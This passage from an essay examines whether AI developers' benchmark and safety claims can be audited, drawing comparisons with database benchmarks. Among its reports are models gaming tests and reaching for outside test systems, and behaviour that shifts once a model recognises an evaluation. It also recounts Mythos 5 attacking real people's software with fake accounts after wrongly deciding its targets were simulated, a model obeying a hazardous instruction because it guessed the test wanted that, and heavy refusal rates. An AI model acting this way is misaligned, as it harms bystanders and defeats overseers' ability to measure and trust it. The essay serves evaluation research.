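4. Somebody has both the motive and the means to check.
5. A false claim costs the vendor.
6. The test measures what matters.

Other industries never met all six perfectly, but if one of them fails badly, an honest auditor may approve a worthless result.

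### The model on sale

Dell can identify the server that earned its TPC score, but an AI developer sells access under a product name, and the system behind that name can vary. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, explains that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic sold the previous version in the same two forms. It tested Mythos 5.1 when it assessed the model's overall risk, but only vetted customers could use Mythos directly. Everyone else got Fable 5.1, whose filters Anthropic expected to block some harmless requests along with the dangerous ones. A Mythos score in biology or cybersecurity may therefore overstate what most customers can do with the model.

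A product's behaviour can also change while its name stays the same. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations to track 20 kinds of misbehaviour across four OpenAI models. The rate of a typical kind varied more while a single model was in use than between successive models. OpenAI changed the models' standing instructions and made other adjustments during that time, so the models themselves may not have caused the variation, but customers would experience it either way.

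One answer is to date every result and repeat the test after each change. A developer could also keep selling the tested version under a fixed name and confirm in writing that nothing has changed, much as Arena requires for models that join its leaderboard before release. This is practical for the model, but a developer may have to change its filters within hours when somebody finds a way around them. The developer would also have to tell outsiders about each change, since they could easily have missed the hidden limits that Anthropic first put on Fable 5 in June 2026.

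### Rules for a valid run

A specification for testing AI models has to settle details that database engineers never had to consider. In summer 2025, OpenAI ran its own safety tests on Anthropic's Claude models and found that they resisted one kind of jailbreak (a prompt meant to get around a model's safeguards) better with reasoning switched off (OpenAI, 2025). In another jailbreak test, Claude did as well as OpenAI's o3 once OpenAI allowed for the automatic grader's mistakes. Two honest testers could therefore rank the same models differently if only one of them switched reasoning off or corrected for the grader's mistakes.

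The rules also have to cover models that cheat. AISI uses a monitor to detect cheating in its tests but treats the results as a lower bound on cheating, because the monitor may miss some. In one test that AISI had accidentally made impossible, a model wrote code and ran it on an outside service to try to reach AISI's test systems. If a model got the answer that way, a scorer that checked only the answer would count it as a success.

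Some cheating looks more like ordinary benchmark tuning. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a programming task that rewarded speed. The model did an unusual amount of the work outside the timed part of the program and tuned its code to the test data. The TPC's Clause 0.2 forbids vendors from building features mainly for the benchmark, but here the model found the loophole during the run, perhaps without its developer intending it. An auditor would have to read records of the runs as well as check the settings.

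No single harness and budget will suit every model, but a specification can allow two categories, as ARC Prize plans to do by publishing both a standard score and the developer's own.

Secrecy is a harder problem. In *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation*, Ghosh, ariG23498 and colleagues (2026) point out that private methods, code and data make an evaluation more difficult for others to examine, but a developer can train its next model on anything public. The best compromise is probably to publish the harness, the budget and the scoring rules, and let only auditors see the tasks.

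This condition looks like the easiest of the six to meet, because it mainly requires the companies to agree on rules. But they would have to agree much faster than the TPC's members did, because AI benchmarks go out of date quickly.

### Evaluation awareness

Language models can often recognise a test without anybody programming them to, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write software that recognised an emissions test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that in a test before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an evaluation. The Chinese news site ifeng reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts.

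The 96% figure comes from one model in one test, and considering a possibility is weaker than believing it. But tests are very easy for models to recognise. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. For every kind of traditional test, it labelled at least 98.9% of the records as evaluations. It gave the same label to 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations. It relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named "solution.py".

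Outsiders may miss a model's awareness that it is being tested. *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, found no sign of this awareness in Claude Fable 5.2, the same model as Mythos 5.2. The robot tasks may have aroused less suspicion. However, the researchers could read only summaries of Fable's reasoning, and *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' values bias their answers, warns that such summaries may omit remarks about being in a test.

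A model may also reason without writing its thoughts down. According to ifeng, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra could, without writing out any steps, solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The best model AISI had tested before could do this only for problems that would take about 6 minutes.

Awareness of being tested matters only if it changes what a model does. The best evidence comes from experiments that vary only what the tester tells the model. peralice added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and in 7% with it. The line made little difference for Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and in 53% with it. This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. In *Value Leakage*,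 a similar note reduced bias in almost all the models.

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, by contrast, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) report that all six models they examined handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles worse in safety tests than in comparable real work, so the tests made the models look less safe than they were. Telling a model that it was being evaluated had no significant effect, but telling it what the evaluation measured changed its success rate substantially. The rate moved in opposite directions depending on whether the stated objective was right or wrong.

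These findings may be more consistent than they seem. The notes in the other two experiments announced a test and also told the model that the test was about its behaviour, which comes close to naming the objective. Perhaps a model has to guess what the tester wants before it can adapt, and it can guess wrongly. One model in *SayDo* reasoned that it was in a simulated test and that refusing a hazardous instruction might be correct. It then decided that the test "probably wants the pour done" and followed the instruction.

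Other researchers have found smaller or less consistent effects. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that adding or removing written remarks about being tested had little effect on the answers of openly available models. It also cites Abdelnabi and Salem, who altered models' internal signals of test awareness and found that the effects varied in size and direction between models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) detected such signals in all six models it examined. In the one family it followed through training, altering the signal had a larger effect on behaviour after each successive stage.

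Awareness of a test can therefore change behaviour a lot, but not always for the better, so a reader can't correct a safety score by a standard amount. Developers could help by measuring the effect on each model. Anthropic reported that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the system card barely estimates how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

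Without that information, a good result could reflect either better training or the model's awareness that it is being evaluated. Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 when AISI replayed the July incident in which Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation accounts for the improvement.

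Bad results remain useful, though. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often justified its attacks by reasoning, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends counting misbehaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right because a model that mistakes real people for simulated ones in a test could make the same mistake in real use.

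A model's suspicion that it is being tested is also sometimes harmless. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that a high-stakes task may look like a test wherever it appears. If a model would be just as suspicious of the task in real use, the test still represents that use reasonably well.

The most promising remedy is to build tests from real conversations. Williams and colleagues took the opening parts of past ChatGPT conversations and had a new model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 showed roughly as much evaluation awareness in these simulations as in real conversations, with every measure within a factor of 2.6. The predicted rates of misbehaviour were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release.

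This method works best for ordinary conversations. Agents that edit files and send messages are harder to simulate, because the simulation has to imitate everything their actions would affect. When a second model did this using four kinds of supporting information, including a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a detector could hardly distinguish simulated runs from real ones. OpenAI had all that information for its own employees' work, but an outside tester usually would not.

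### Rivals as testers

Competitors did much of the checking in the database industry, and AI developers have shown that they can do it too. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models and published the results. Both relaxed some safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through the public API.

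In OpenAI's tests for invented facts, the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made more false statements. The Claude models matched o3 or did slightly better at keeping secrets in their instructions. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* reports that Anthropic found o3 and o4-mini overall as well aligned as its own models, or better. Anthropic also found some worrying behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially when users tried to misuse them.

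Each company published some findings favorable to its rival, and these are more believable than the findings favorable to itself. The exercise was still a poor way to rank the models. OpenAI wrote that it wasn't aiming for an exact comparison, partly because each company knew its own models much better. In one test, OpenAI reused attack prompts that people had discovered while targeting particular OpenAI models, so the test could have missed weaknesses peculiar to Claude.

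Two companies that test each other by agreement have a reason to be gentle, but they also have a reason to be harsh, since they compete for the same customers. The criticisms they published suggest that they were not entirely gentle. The bigger difference from the TPC is that a TPC member can challenge a competitor's result without the competitor's permission. This exercise required each AI developer to help the other, and either could have refused.

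Government testers also depend on companies' cooperation. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). AISI tested Mythos 5.2 before its release, but a tester that sees only some versions can't show how a company's models change from each version to the next.

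OpenAI has agreed to a more generous arrangement with Apollo Research, described in Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Six evaluators will work inside OpenAI for four months and look for signs that models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them. They will study training and internal use as well as tests. Apollo is allowed to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly, so it can at least tell readers if OpenAI withheld something important.

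Outsiders can do some of this work without permission. Williams and colleagues repeated their simulation with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The WildChat estimates were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from OpenAI's recent private data. The WildChat simulation correctly predicted which of two models would behave better in 64% of comparisons, against 50% for guessing. A rival or a university could use this method to spot a large discrepancy, but it would be of little use in settling a close dispute.

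### What a false claim costs

If a false claim brings in $50 million and has a 10% chance of being exposed, the penalty must exceed $500 million to deter a company that weighs only money. California's maximum fine of $1 million is far too small. An EU fine of 3% of worldwide turnover could be large enough for a big developer, but the Commission can impose it only for breaches of the AI Act, and an exaggerated programming score may not be one.

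Reputation could matter more than fines, because many customers can switch to another company's model fairly easily. But models change so quickly that their faults may become known too late to influence buyers. When OpenAI and Anthropic published their tests of each other in August 2025, OpenAI had already launched GPT-5, so Anthropic's criticisms applied to OpenAI's older models. A buyer could reasonably ignore those criticisms, and a seller could always claim that its next model had fixed the fault.

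A claim that nobody can show to be false is also hard to punish. If a developer rates a risk as "low" and a disaster follows, the company may just have been unlucky. A forecast of how often a model will misbehave is much easier to check. One forecast in the OpenAI study was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but acts as if it had searched for information. OpenAI's method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, and the measured rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

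To their credit, OpenAI's researchers published this forecasting error. They had settled on the forecast before looking at the results, though only after the model's release. If developers published such forecasts in every system card, buyers could see which companies' forecasts were usually right. But both the forecast and the result came from OpenAI's own logs and grading model. Unless an outsider can inspect the logs, a dishonest company could make the two agree.

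### Rare failures and people who aren't customers

A good database benchmark measures roughly what buyers want, such as fast transactions at a low price. Safety claims are harder to test because the failures that matter most may be extremely rare.

Suppose that a system fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which for small p is close to e^(−pn). The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance. Setting e^(−pn) = 0.05 gives pn = ln 20, or about 3, so

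p ≈ 3/n.

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 1,000. A tester still can't be sure the true rate is lower, because a system that fails once in 1,000 trials on average would pass all 3,000 about one time in twenty.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures that rate would cause in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | 150,000 |
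| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 300 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 |

Thirty million trials would cost $82.5 million at the $2.75 per task that Artificial Analysis paid for Claude Fable 5. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a simulation of one million conversations would probably miss a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million. The chance of seeing it at least once in that simulation is just under 10%.

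The bound is also too low if the trials aren't independent. A tester who runs 30 scenarios 100 times each has 3,000 trials. But if a model's behaviour depends almost entirely on the scenario, the test provides little more information than 30 independent trials, and the bound is closer to 10%.

Testers can do better by concentrating on dangerous situations. Suppose a failure can happen only when a user asks about germs that cause disease, and such requests make up one in 10,000 conversations. If the tester runs 3,000 independent conversations of that kind and sees no failures, the bound is 1 in 1,000 for those conversations and 1 in 10 million for all conversations. Reaching the same bound with ordinary conversations would take 30 million of them without a failure. But the tester has to know where the failure can happen, and a new model may fail in a situation nobody thought to test.

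Revealing a problem through a few failures can take far fewer trials than ruling one out. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that 9 of the 43 runs in AISI's July test of Mythos 5 affected real people and organisations. If the runs were independent, the true rate under those conditions was probably between 11% and 35%. Even 11% is alarming, although AISI was testing the model without its usual safeguards.

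The people affected in that test were not Anthropic's customers. A customer can find out whether a model writes useful code and switch if it doesn't, but a stranger whose software project the model attacks can't protect it by switching models. Buyers' demand for trustworthy figures drove benchmarking in the database industry, but it gives AI developers much less reason to measure harm to people who aren't customers. Laws or public testers would have to provide that reason.

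Even after such harm has happened, its measured rate depends heavily on what counts as a trial. When Anthropic searched its records for break-ins by Claude, it found a rate of one in 47,000 transcripts in the first search but one in 120 million in a wider search. The wider search deliberately included much work in which Claude had no obvious way to reach the internet. A developer could truthfully quote the second figure and make the risk seem far too low, so a safety benchmark needs rules for what counts as a trial.

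### Claims that need no auditor

Some claims about AI avoid all these difficulties because anyone can check the result directly. For example, in 2026 a counterexample found with Anthropic's Fable model showed that the long-standing Jacobian conjecture in algebra is false in three or more dimensions.

The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which use only addition and multiplication to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. Each map has a Jacobian determinant, which describes how much the map stretches or shrinks space near each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. A reader can check a counterexample by calculating the determinant, confirming that it is the same non-zero number everywhere, and then confirming that two different inputs give the same output. No map can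 undo the original in that case, because it would have to turn one output back into two different inputs.

In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it. A reader can check the counterexample without trusting Anthropic, knowing which harness the model used or worrying about whether the model recognised a test.

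A computer can do a similar check on long proofs. A mathematician or an AI model writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program checks that every step follows from the ones before. Readers still have to check that the formal statement matches the announced result, but that is usually much less work than checking the whole proof.

These checks establish that the mathematical result is correct, but they don't show how many attempts the model needed, how much those attempts cost, how much a person helped, or whether the version available to customers could do the same. An auditor would still need to check any claims about these.

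Most safety claims have no equivalent either. One attack can disprove the claim that a model never attacks strangers, just as one counterexample can disprove a conjecture, but no similarly short calculation can prove that it never will. A developer might be able to prove that a small program around the model, such as one that blocks network connections, works as specified. Somebody would still have to install it correctly, and Claude's break-ins happened because of a misconfigured test environment.
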